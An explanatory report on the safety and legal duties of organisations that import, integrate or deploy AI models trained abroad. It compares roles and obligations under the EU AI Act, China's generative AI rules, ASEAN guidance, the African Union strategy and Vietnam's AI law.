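# Safety duties of those who import, integrate and deploy AI models trained elsewhere

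## Imported models and the four sets of rules

Organisations that bring in (importers), build on (integrators) or use (deployers) AI models that someone else trained have safety duties, some legal and some only recommended. These duties matter most in countries that train no frontier models, which is nearly all countries. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing code and sorting job applications, and can fit into many products. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies try.

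A regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta has little power over a company in California that trains an imported model. It has much more power over the integrator (the local firm that builds a product on the model) and the deployer (the bank or ministry that uses the product under its own authority). Much of a country's practical power over AI safety therefore lies in what it requires of integrators and deployers.

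### Where the models come from

Most notable AI models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. The count uses a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, which picks the models by hand, so the list is not complete, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". The two countries' share is even larger when models are weighted by the computing power used to train them. Poleg, who adds up Epoch AI's estimates by country, found that as of August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all of that computing power.

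Some training does happen elsewhere. Mistral, a French company, develops general-purpose models, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all of it. Neither is at the frontier. On 3 December 2026 the top score among publicly available models belonged to Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

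A country without a frontier developer can still obtain a model if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run and alter them without the developer's involvement. The leading open-weight models are months behind proprietary ones. Raschka measured the gap by taking each leading open-weight model's score and finding the first day that a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

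The gap is wider on some tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. This may be because developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen. If so, the longer figure is probably the better guide for a hospital or bank, because developers haven't seen its cases either. On any of these measures, though, a worrying ability that appears first in a closed model is likely to appear within a year in an open one, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

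Computing power is also scarce outside a few places, and running a large model takes a lot of it even if the model was trained elsewhere. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a University of Oxford study that found cloud data centres renting AI chips to the public in only 33 countries. In 24 of these countries the hardware was good enough to train models, while the other nine could only run existing ones. Brazil was the only country in South America with any such data centres, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. According to iAfrica, foreign companies own all four South African sites.

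Such counts are crude. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes a similar method, warns that the method records which types of chip a location offers but not how many. The OECD also explains that location matters to regulators because a government can enforce standards on whoever runs machines on its territory. Most African and South American governments lack even that power over the public cloud.

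### From developer to affected person

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer in California trains a model, choosing the data and the kinds of request that the model should refuse. A cloud host runs the model on its chips in Ireland. A software firm in Warsaw, the integrator, writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to job applications and sells the result as a tool that sorts CVs. The tool is an AI system, meaning a model plus the software around it. A hospital group in Lisbon, the deployer, decides which vacancies to use it for, where to set the cut-off score and whether a recruiter reads applications that score below it. A nurse, the affected person, applies and gets a rejection, and may never learn that software played a part.

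Suppose the tool ranks nurses with Brazilian diplomas too low. The developer's training data might hold few such diplomas. The Warsaw firm might have written an instruction that favours "recognised European qualifications". Or the hospital might have set the cut-off so high that a small bias in the scores excludes a whole group. Only the hospital sees the rejections, not the developer, but the hospital can't look inside the model and often has little published information about it. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models of 2025, and the developers of 80 of them released no training code. Several leading companies also withhold the size of their training data. Nobody in the chain has all the information, and a duty is only useful if it falls on someone who can see or change what went wrong.

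Real chains are often shorter. Google develops models, hosts them and sells applications built on them, and a large bank may be its own integrator. Chains can also cross more borders. If the toolmaker had been in Bangalore, a European company that brought the tool to market under the toolmaker's name would have had its own duties as an importer.

### Hosted and downloaded models

The Warsaw firm can get its model in two ways, and the choice decides who can still intervene later.

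With a hosted model, the parameters stay on the machines of the developer or a cloud company. The integrator's software sends a request over an API (application programming interface) and receives the model's answer. This was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models counted by Stanford HAI. Since every request passes through the host's servers, the host can watch for misuse, add filters, repair a fault for all customers at once or cut a customer off. The integrator gives up some control, because applicants' files go to outside servers, perhaps in another country, and the developer may change or retire the version that the integrator tested.

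An integrator that downloads a model copies its parameters onto machines it owns or rents. Personal data can stay in-house, and the model changes only when the integrator changes it. But the developer can't see what anyone does with that copy, repair it or take it back. The download also doesn't include any filters the developer ran alongside the hosted version. Some downloaded models are small, such as one Mozilla mentions that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone with no signal. The most capable ones need racks of specialised chips, so a country with few data centres may end up renting foreign machines to run them.

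The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. Under the ban, a provider that keeps control of its system through a platform or web interface may need to track and report misuse. If users get round the safeguards of an openly released system, the corrections expected of the provider depend partly on how it distributed the system.

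In an intermediate case, a cloud company downloads an open-weight model and sells API access to it. To the Warsaw firm this looks like any other hosted model, but the cloud company is the one that can monitor the model and switch it off, and the developer may not know about the arrangement. An integrator therefore needs to know whether a model is hosted and, if so, by whom.

The label "open" can also mislead because a model described this way may not be open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open-source AI as including the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Someone who downloads such a model can test it freely but can't check what it was trained on. Some licences also forbid commercial use, which would prevent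 the Warsaw firm from using those models.

Either kind of model may allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour by altering its parameters, whereas written instructions guide its behaviour without altering them. If the Warsaw firm fine-tuned a model on ten thousand past hiring decisions, the model would pick up any prejudices those decisions contained. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

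### The four sets of rules

Two of the four sets of rules come from China, which trains some of the best models in the world, and the EU, which trains a few. These two sets are still the fullest examples of deployer duties, because they apply to offering or using an AI system, regardless of who trained its model. They are also the only ones of the four that bind companies directly.

**The EU AI Act** is a regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without further national legislation. It covers providers (who develop a system, or have one developed, and market it under their own name), importers and deployers, among others. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the Act's four risk levels, from nine banned practices down to minimal-risk systems, for which the Act adds almost no requirements. The main safety requirements apply to high-risk systems, the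 level just below the bans.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of its role in a regulated product. An annex to the Act lists the sensitive uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, access to public benefits and policing. The product route covers a system that is, or is a safety component of, something EU product law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The amended text narrows this route by excluding AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product, unless its failure would endanger someone. Classification depends on the system's purpose, not on how powerful the model is. The model that sorts CVs in Lisbon could also write the hospital's newsletter, but only the CV sorting would be high-risk.

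The Omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. EU lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

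| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices; duties on staff training in AI, which the Omnibus later softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of those who develop general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
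| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay covers deployers as well as providers, so the Lisbon hospital has no high-risk duties under the Act in December 2026. Data protection law still applies to it, and the law firm COBALT stresses that the transparency duties took effect on time. If the Warsaw firm lawfully puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the high-risk rules may never apply to the tool in a private hospital. If the tool is intended for public authorities, provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

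**China's rules** centre on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which are binding and took effect in August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. They cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including a firm whose application runs on another company's model. Such a firm is responsible for the content its service produces and must complete a filing or a lighter registration with the authorities. The Measures do not cover companies that use generative AI only internally. Government offices that use large models have separate instructions.

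The *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* from **ASEAN**, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, is voluntary. It is for organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI, roughly systems that predict or classify, in commercial settings. It defines a deployer as an entity that uses or implements an AI system, whether its own staff or an outside developer built it. The guide recommends that deployers disclose their use of AI, test regularly for bias and match the degree of human involvement to the risk. It also recommends that deployers who buy a system work with its developer to achieve transparency. The guide leaves generative AI, including how developers and deployers should share responsibility for it, to later guidance. It doesn't override national law, and only national law can bind a company in the region.

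The **African Union**'s *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which its Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024, is a policy document and places no enforceable duty on a hospital or a software firm. It sets out five focus areas and fifteen areas for action, including regulation, technical standards for safety and the use of AI in public services. It is addressed mainly to governments, which it urges to write national AI strategies, set up governance mechanisms and develop "agile regulatory instruments" for the safety of advanced systems. It also identifies a danger particular to importers, which is that the data behind AI systems usually come from developed countries, so a system may carry biases that its makers had no occasion to notice.

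## Who counts as a deployer, an importer or a developer

Under the AI Act, the Warsaw firm is a provider and the Lisbon hospital is a deployer, and a provider has many more duties. Before selling a high-risk system, it must assess the risks, document how the system works, show that the system meets the Act's requirements and attach a CE mark (the label for products that comply with EU rules). After the sale, it must monitor how the system performs. A deployer's duties mostly concern how it uses the system. But a deployer that changes the system can acquire the provider's duties too, sometimes without meaning to.

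### The EU's roles

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act, which defines four main roles. A person, company or public body can hold any of them.

| Role | Who holds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, for payment or free. Putting a system into service under one's own name also counts. | The Warsaw firm, for the CV sorter; the Californian developer, for the model |
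| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes | The Lisbon hospital |
| Importer | Whoever is based in the EU and places on its market a system bearing the name or trademark of someone based outside | A Lisbon company that brings in a Bangalore firm's CV sorter under the Bangalore name |
| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market | A reseller of the Warsaw tool |

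"Putting into service" includes building a system for one's own use. A ministry that builds a tool for its own staff is therefore both provider and deployer, even if nobody outside the ministry uses it. The same is true if a contractor writes the code, as long as the tool carries the ministry's name.

The importer's role is narrower than the everyday word suggests. It covers only finished systems, not models, that bear a foreign provider's name. The Warsaw firm brings Californian technology into Europe but sells the product under its own name, so it is a provider. Most firms that "import AI" in the ordinary sense are probably providers or deployers rather than importers. An importer must check the foreign provider's paperwork before the system goes on sale.

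A foreign provider that places a system on the EU market has the same role under the Act as a European one. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, it covers a company in Bangalore that scores applicants in Lisbon on its own machines and sends back a ranking for use there.

### Roles in China, ASEAN and the African Union

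Whether China's Interim Measures apply depends on the audience for the service. They define a service provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through a programmable interface. A shop whose public chatbot calls another company's model over an API is therefore a service provider, and the company selling that API can be one too. The Measures exempt internal use and, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, organisations that only develop generative AI.

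The EU and China can treat the same product very differently. A hospital's internal tool for sorting CVs is high-risk in the EU but falls outside China's Interim Measures. A shop's public chatbot counts as a generative AI service in China, while in the EU the main requirement is that customers are told they are talking to a machine.

Chinese rules on deep synthesis, which covers generated text, voices, images and virtual people, add the role of "technical supporter", a company that supplies the technology behind someone else's service. 解 and colleagues explain that both the service provider and the technical supporter must file their algorithms with the regulator if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

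ASEAN uses looser terms. Its "deployer" covers both a bank that bought its system and a bank that wrote its own. A developer designs, codes or produces a system. A user is anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who interacts with the system and can be affected by its decisions, so the recruiter and the rejected nurse are both users. The definitions don't include importers or cover what happens when a deployer alters a system it bought. These gaps matter little in a voluntary guide, but a government that copied the definitions into binding law would have to decide who is responsible for an altered system.

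The African Union's strategy gives companies no legal roles, so any such roles have to come from national law.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act gives a deployer, importer, distributor or anyone else the duties of a high-risk system's provider if they do one of three things:

1. They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
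2. They make a substantial modification to such a system, and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose that the provider assessed. Retraining that changes who gets rejected would very likely qualify, but changing the colours on the screen would not. Under a recital of the Act, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, a system may keep learning after its sale without a new assessment if the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance. So if the Warsaw firm tested a defined range of adjustments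 before selling its tool, a hospital that stayed within that range should remain a deployer.

General chatbots are harder to classify. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in instructions, sales material and technical documents, and chatbot makers tend to say their products can do almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat such a system as high-risk from the start, unless its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) notes that many makers advertise their products for recruitment and public-sector decisions, and may not be able to rely on a disclaimer.

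If the final guidelines keep this approach, a customer's role will depend on how the maker markets the system. The rule on new purposes covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If a maker promotes its chatbot for every kind of office work and a hospital uses it to rank job applicants, the draft's logic implies that the chatbot was high-risk all along, its maker is the provider, and the hospital arguably remains a deployer. If the maker had clearly excluded hiring, the hospital would have become the provider. Commentators lean towards placing the duties on the customer. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks that a deployer who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would likely become its provider, and DLA Piper says that this may happen.

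The draft would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and has promised others on substantial modification in its plan, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. There is some time left to settle the matter, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the part of the Act containing Article 25 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses.

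### What the original provider still owes

When someone else takes over as provider, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system. It keeps its duties for the copies that other customers use unchanged. It must also cooperate closely with the newcomer, and the 2026 amendment spells out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets a provider's obligations
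- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Trade secrets keep their legal protection, so the newcomer probably can't demand source code or a model's parameters.

The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Presumably a firm can't use this exemption if the system it sold was already high-risk. But the exemption could remove most of the duty for general chatbots. Under the draft guidelines, a chatbot avoids high-risk status only if its maker consistently excludes high-risk uses, and a maker that does this probably also qualifies for the exemption. A hospital that used such a chatbot for a high-risk purpose anyway would have to show that the system met the Act's requirements without seeing how its maker had tested it.

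This result is defensible because a maker shouldn't have to support a use it forbade. But it gives a cautious maker a reason to forbid every high-risk use on paper. The main check on this is the draft's rule that marketing must match the terms of service.

### Agreements with suppliers

A provider also needs information about parts it bought and did not modify. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

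Suppliers who publish their tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model. If the Warsaw firm downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro and built its CV sorter on it, the wording seems to require a written agreement with Moonshot AI, even though Moonshot AI may be unaware of the firm.

Schnurr points out that a provider can't sign a contract with a supplier it can't identify. Some AI systems call outside web services, which can't know they have become part of a high-risk system. Making a service free doesn't solve the problem either, since free web services rarely come with an open-source licence. Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers who have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect what it needed from its own suppliers.

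This would be far easier to follow and would spare a large model developer from dealing with every high-risk product built on its model through a cloud company. The Act contains little about what suppliers further up the chain owe one another. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its views.

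The model developer's documentation is another source of information for the Warsaw firm. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models have had to give those who build on them documentation since August 2025, covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer can avoid these duties by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU. An integrator should therefore read a foreign model's licence before building on it.

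### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

A firm that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new general-purpose model, whatever its role in relation to the finished system. The Act doesn't specify how much change this takes. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the firm becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

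The one-third threshold is only an indicator, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists fixed thresholds of a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The Commission meant these for modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model's training took.

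Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less computation than these figures. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters with one pass over 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The lower fixed threshold is roughly 8,000 times that, and the higher one roughly 800,000 times. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission expects only a few modifiers to become model providers.

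Those few modifiers need only document their own changes and the new training data, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

Below the threshold, nobody is clearly responsible for keeping the model's documentation accurate. The modifier has no duty, as a model provider, to record new biases or risks. Orrick infers from the lack of a rule that the original developer remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act gives the developer no right to learn what the modifier did, so Orrick suggests that developers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. This is difficult for an open-weight model, which loses the Act's open-source exemptions if its licence restricts modification too much. The guidelines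 also leave open whether several small rounds of fine-tuning count together towards the threshold.

A firm can calculate beforehand how much computing power a modification will use, but this doesn't measure how much the modification changes the model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has described a way to measure how far a model's behaviour changes after modification, which could form part of a broader test. Whether small modifiers should have such duties at all is a separate question.

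### One benefits agency, four sets of rules

Suppose a foreign company trains a general-purpose model. A local software firm uses it to build an assistant that reads benefit claims and recommends approval or refusal. A public benefits agency buys the assistant, and its caseworkers make the final decisions.

In the EU the assistant is high-risk because of its use. The caseworkers don't change this, because human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Splitting the assistant into a program that reads documents and another that scores them wouldn't help either, since linked systems are classified as a whole under the guidelines. The Act has an exception for narrow procedural tasks, but DLA Piper notes that it never covers profiling of people, which an eligibility assistant probably does. A tool that only sorted incoming post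 might qualify. The foreign company is the provider of the model, the local firm is the provider of the assistant and the agency is a deployer. There is no importer, because the assistant bears a local name.

If the agency puts its own name on the assistant, it becomes the provider, even if the code is unchanged. Its contract can leave the duties with the local firm. The draft guidelines repeat this exception but don't specify whether a regulator could still pursue the agency if the firm failed. If the duties pass to the agency, the firm must hand over documentation, disclose known failures and allow testing.

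The agency's role is less certain if it fine-tunes the assistant on 10,000 past decisions. That fine-tuning would be thousands of times below the threshold for a new model. But if the local firm's conformity assessment did not foresee it, and the assistant now refuses different people than before, the agency has probably made a substantial modification and become the assistant's provider. If the firm planned and assessed that kind of fine-tuning, the agency remains a deployer. An older assistant could also lose the extra time, until August 2030, that the Act allows for public authorities' systems if its design changes significantly.

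The agency might also skip the local firm and build the assistant itself. If it writes an application around a general model and puts it into service under its own name, it meets the basic definition of a provider, and Article 25 isn't needed to make it one. If it only gives a ready-made chatbot the benefit rules and tells caseworkers to paste in claims, its role depends on the chatbot maker's documents. If the maker has clearly excluded such uses, the agency becomes the provider and can expect no help from the maker. The agency arguably remains a deployer if the maker has advertised the chatbot to benefits offices. The cheapest way to get an assistant is therefore also the most likely to leave the agency with a provider's duties and little of the knowledge needed to carry them out.

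In China, the rules that apply depend first on who uses the assistant. If only caseworkers do, the instructions for government offices apply but the Interim Measures don't, whether the agency rebrands the assistant, fine-tunes it or builds its own. If claimants can use it on a public website, it is a generative AI service offered to the public, probably by the agency if the site carries its name. Such a service needs a filing or a registration if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Registration is the lighter process and is for applications that directly call a model already filed, so it would be available only if the foreign company's model had been filed. If the agency fine-tuned the model, it would probably need a full filing, because it would be offering an altered model.

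Under the ASEAN guide, the agency is a deployer in every version of the example. It is also a developer if it builds the assistant itself, and fine-tuning might make it one, depending on what "produces" means. Its classification doesn't change what it must do, and the guide largely excludes public agencies' assistants built on language models. In an African Union country, the agency's role depends on that country's laws.

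## What is binding in Southeast Asia and Africa

A public agency or company that buys an AI system in Southeast Asia or Africa will find plenty of written advice but much less law. A recommendation describes good practice that the buyer is free to ignore. A policy commitment is a government's promise to do something, such as set up a regulator, and a government that breaks it answers to voters and other governments rather than to a court. An enforceable duty requires a particular person or organisation to act, and gives a regulator, a court or an injured person some way to compel them. The same sentence about human oversight could appear in any of these, so the wording doesn't reliably show whether a text is binding.

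| Text | Who it expects to act | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN guide (2024) | Organisations that develop or deploy AI, and governments | Recommendation |
| ASEAN generative AI guide (2025) | Regional policymakers | Recommendation |
| African Union strategy (2024) | Mainly member states and the African Union Commission | Policy commitment |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Enforceable duty, with extra time for older systems |
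| Malaysia's AI Governance Bill | Developers and deployers | None until it becomes law |
| Data protection acts in both regions | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data | Enforceable duty |

### The regional texts

The 2024 ASEAN guide is the most useful of the regional texts for a deployer. It sets out levels of human involvement and includes a template for assessing risk. A bank in Jakarta could build a decent internal policy from it, but the guide gives nobody the power to check whether the bank does so.

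The guide's 2025 companion, ASEAN's *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, is a resource for policymakers. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, its recommendations are addressed only to regional policymakers, not to national governments. The practices in the 2024 guide also apply to generative AI unless the new guide specifies otherwise, so the Jakarta bank can reasonably apply the older advice to a customer chatbot.

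The bank still won't learn which of the chatbot's failures are its own responsibility and which are the model developer's. The 2025 guide acknowledges that control can shift between developers, deployers and users. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, it proposes that ASEAN help these groups, along with regulators, cloud companies and civil society, reach a common understanding of shared responsibility. The guide also recognises that deployers need information from the developers whose models they use. But a deployer in Southeast Asia mostly gets what it can negotiate, without the written agreements that the EU will require.

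ASEAN's leaders agreed at their October 2025 summit to set up a regional AI safety network. Such a network can pool expertise and tests, but the national bodies it would draw on are new. Malaysia was still developing its AI safety institute in late November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

The African Union's strategy leaves most of its implementation to member states. Akana and King'ori explain in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that, under the strategy, governments should begin with their existing laws on data protection, cybersecurity and consumer protection, and amend them where AI creates new risks. They would then look for gaps, including in their standards for buying AI. The strategy also calls for independent national institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give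 people redress.

The strategy proposes a continental ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop novel, large-scale systems. Africa imports most of its models, so the board would review almost none of the systems in use there.

A strategy can become binding through national legislation or a treaty, but the African Union has been slow to bring digital treaties into force. It adopted the Malabo Convention on data protection, electronic commerce and cybersecurity in 2014. The convention needed ratification by 15 of the union's 55 members to take effect and got the fifteenth in 2023, as Akana and King’ori recount.

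The African Union's strategy set aside 2025 and 2026 for governance structures, national strategies and fundraising. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects are due to start only in 2028. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that the union has appointed an advisory group on AI's effects on peace, security and governance. The appointment fulfils one of the strategy's requests but creates no new duties for deployers such as hospitals and banks.

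### Who owes what under Vietnam's law

Vietnam became the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force when its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The National Assembly had passed the law on 10 December 2025. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that the law takes many of its concepts from the EU AI Act.

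VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government's English translation, sets out how the law divides responsibilities. The law applies to foreign as well as Vietnamese organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, but not to systems solely for defence, security or cryptography.

| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever designs, builds, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model or system, with direct control over the method, training data or parameters | After a serious incident, fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities |
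| Provider | Whoever puts a system on the market or into use under their own name, whether or not they built it | Classify the system's risk before use. If it is high-risk, also manage risks and data, keep technical records, design for human intervention and have the system's conformity assessed |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under their control in professional, commercial or service work | Report serious incidents. If the system is high-risk, also keep to its classified purpose, protect data, keep people able to intervene and inform those affected |
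| User | Whoever interacts directly with a system or uses its output | Report serious incidents. If the system is high-risk, also follow operating procedures and make no unauthorised changes |

The law has three risk levels. High-risk systems can cause significant harm to life, health, rights or public interests. Medium-risk systems can confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. All other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any medium- or high-risk ones. To help providers classify their systems, the government published a list of high-risk systems, which has 46 entries according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of ‘high-risk’ AI systems* (2026).

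A deployer inherits the provider's classification. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to assess a system whose workings it can't examine, but it also inherits any mistakes the provider made. The ministry can order a new classification or suspend use of the system if an inspection finds errors or dishonest declarations.

Vietnam and the EU treat altered systems differently. Suppose a benefits agency in Hanoi fine-tunes its assistant on past decisions. In the EU, this might make the agency the provider. In Vietnam, the agency must work with the provider to reclassify the system if the change creates new or higher risks, but the change alone doesn't transfer the provider's duties to the agency. The agency would probably also count as a developer, because it chose the training data and the definition includes fine-tuning, with no minimum amount of computing power. This has limited effect,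 as most of a developer's specific duties arise after an incident.

Vietnamese law has no separate role for importers, but a foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs certification by an outside body before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. These rules apply to the finished system, so a Hanoi software firm that sells an assistant under its own name is the provider. The American company that supplies the underlying model doesn't appear to need a contact point for the assistant.

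Another rule could affect imported models more. Important AI applications in essential sectors must run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them. That infrastructure includes company-owned as well as state-owned machines. A listed application presumably couldn't rely on a model hosted in California, so its deployer would need an open-weight model or a foreign developer willing to host in Vietnam.

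The definition of a user is also very broad. It sensibly covers the agency's caseworkers, who are the first to see a bad recommendation, but it also covers a claimant who types questions into the agency's website. Read literally, the law requires the claimant to record and report a serious incident. A regulator is unlikely to pursue claimants for failing to report, and the government still has to set rules on how responsibilities vary with an incident's severity.

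Not all of this applies yet to systems that were already running when the law took effect. LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) sets a transition period of 12 to 18 months, depending on the field, so the deadlines fall between March and September 2027. These systems can stay in use until then unless they pose serious risks.

### Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines

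Malaysia has drafted an AI bill but not yet tabled it in parliament. Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026) reported in June that the draft would hold people or organisations accountable for harm or risk from the use of AI. It would regulate both developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). In October the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that the bill was expected to be tabled in early 2027.

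The minister told parliament on 24 November that the bill would create a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, which the government would use to find patterns of risk and improve safeguards. The mechanism would connect to existing channels to avoid duplication; for example, the health ministry would handle mental health. Xinhua also reports plans for mandatory responses to high-risk uses, including chatbots that children may come to depend on emotionally. The bill doesn't bind Malaysian deployers yet.

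Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines had no comprehensive AI law in force when Vietnam's took effect. Indonesia's communications ministry issued guidance on AI ethics in a 2023 circular. Thailand consulted on draft principles for an AI law in 2025. Members of the Philippine Congress have introduced several AI bills.

Data protection law places some duties on organisations that deploy AI. Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 lets people object to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or significant effects on them. In the Philippines, the rules that implement the Data Privacy Act of 2012 require a person's consent before an organisation makes a solely automated decision with legal effects. Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019 has no equally specific right. A bank that uses one imported credit model in all three countries therefore already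 has different duties in each.

### Data protection law in Africa

The five African countries in the table below have published plans for AI, but they mostly commit governments rather than companies. Akana and King'ori, writing soon after the continental strategy was adopted, listed Egypt and Nigeria among the countries with national AI strategies. Rwanda had a national policy, while Kenya and South Africa were still defining their approaches. South Africa published a policy framework for comment in 2024, with a provisional section on safety and security.

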